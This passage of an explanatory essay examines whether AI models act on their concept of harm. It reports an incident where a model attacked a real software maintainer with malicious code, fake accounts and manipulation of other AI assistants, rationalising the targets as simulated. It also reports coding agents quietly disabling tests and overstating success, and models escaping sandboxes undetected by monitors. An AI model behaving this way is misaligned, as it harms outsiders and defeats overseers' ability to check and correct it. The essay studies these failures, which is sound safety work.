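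Researchers exposed the coin-game agent's shortcut by moving the coin. They could similarly vary the signs that a situation is a test while keeping the potential harm the same, but removing every sign is hard. Comparisons with real use, like the one by Hsu and Arnesen, avoid this difficulty, although the real situations never match the tests exactly.

### Knowing what harm is and acting on it

An assistant could have exactly the human concept of honesty, down to the borderline cases, and still lie. A con artist, for example, needs a good grasp of honesty to know which true statements will mislead and which lies people will believe. Sharing a concept is therefore not enough for alignment, because the model also has to act on it.

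An incident in July 2026 shows how much the two can differ. AISI was testing Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. It described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

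Järviniemi and colleagues then tested whether the model would have stopped if it had understood the situation. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue in a simulation, and in others asked it about the situation directly.

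With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The information about harm changed what the model said, but the model stopped attacking in most runs only after the team added an explicit prohibition, a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". It then attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

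Mythos 5 may have understood the harm without that affecting what it did. Or it may have had a patchwork, with one set of rules for answering questions and another for difficult tasks. AISI raises a similar possibility, that the model's alignment training carried over less well to long tasks. Some evidence favors the patchwork interpretation, since across the models only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In many runs, the model may not have applied the concept.

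But the mistakes in Mythos 5's reasoning were also one-sided. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The team identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The team calls this motivated reasoning and suspects that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

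Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Something similar happens in ordinary work, though much less often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading oversight, and about 2% severe cases of overstating success. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Those agents almost certainly had the concept, since they had just applied it correctly.

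Even so, the concept matters as well as the motivation. A model that sincerely tries to avoid harm will still cause harm wherever its concept of harm leaves something out.

### Why a patchwork might be safe enough

Human values may be a patchwork too. According to shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, people learn values as many separate influences, or shards, each active only in certain contexts. When a toddler drinks juice and enjoys it, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. This creates a shard that steers the child toward juice when some is nearby and otherwise has little effect. An adult's honesty might also consist of several shards, which would explain how someone can be careful to repay friends and still pad an expense claim.

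If the theory is right, people don't have a single general rule of honesty, so its absence in a model needn't be alarming. But the theory is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't imply that a model's narrower rules have the same gaps as ours. The model that had learned from poisoned fish recipes became malicious when a conversation turned to fishing, which no ordinary person does.

People also act well on imperfect concepts. The heartbeat definition of death did little damage because people noticed when medical advances had made it inadequate and revised it. An agent that doesn't notice when its concept has stopped working, like the one that asked for help mainly at the wall, can't correct it in this way. Human errors also vary from person to person, so colleagues can often catch them, but thousands of copies of one model will misjudge the same case in the same way.

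Developers might therefore combine wide coverage with monitoring. If a patchwork fails in 1 case in 10,000 and a monitor catches 95% of the failures, only 1 case in 200,000 gets through. That would be acceptable for many products, provided the 95% holds for the failures that actually occur. A monitor trained on the same labels may miss the same kinds of cases and catch none of these failures. Motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor that relies on a model's explanations. Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5 in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

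Recent evidence on monitoring is mixed. 凤凰网科技 describes a test in which AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all episodes, so about 16% of episodes ended in an undetected escape. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

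AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. A plan that relies on monitoring to make up for a flawed concept may therefore get weaker with each generation of models.

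A patchwork could be safer than a general rule if the general rule is wrong. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps and a single lapse ruins it. An agent with one general wrong goal pursues it at every step. If an agent with a patchwork acts on that goal with 90% probability at each step, independently, the plan succeeds 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. The emergent misalignment experiments give this argument some support, because those models were worrying for how broadly their bad behavior spread.

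But this argument works only if the agent is incoherent about the goal that causes the damage. Mythos 5 may have had gaps in its concept of harm, but it pursued the exercise persistently and quite coherently, using malicious code, fake accounts and attempts to trick other AI systems. The gaps in its concern for outsiders only removed obstacles to that goal.

### Which uses depend on it most

A filter that blocks harmful requests is probably the least demanding use. It only sorts messages, so it needs no motivation and doesn't search for anything. If it disagreed with human labels on 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, it would make about 100 mistakes per million, which developers could correct as people reported them. The difference becomes more serious when attackers search for mistakes by trying thousands of wordings until one gets through.

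An assistant receives a wider variety of requests than a simple filter does, and some will be unlike anything in its training data. But a person usually reads the answer before acting on it, and a mistake mostly affects one conversation. For contested requests that people's own concepts don't settle, users may also be better off with an assistant that says so than with one that confidently applies a general rule. Developers judge assistants largely by tests, so good behavior that depends on recognizing a test would be a bigger problem in an assistant than in a filter.

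All of these arguments apply to an autonomous agent. It searches for plans that succeed, it may act before anyone has checked its work, and its task can compete with its concern for people. It can also create situations that nobody labeled, as Mythos 5 did when it set up fake accounts. AISI points out that the potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task. An agent that tidies a copy of a spreadsheet can safely have a cruder concept of harm than one that runs a company's network.

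The difference matters at least as much when one model's scores are used to train another, because training searches for whatever the first model scores highly. Suppose answers that exploit a mismatch between the scoring model's concept and the human one start as 1 in 10,000, and each round of training doubles their odds. After 14 rounds, they make up more than half of all answers. An audit of the scoring model before training would probably have missed the mismatch, and if developers use the same model to check the trained one, the exploiting answers will score very well.
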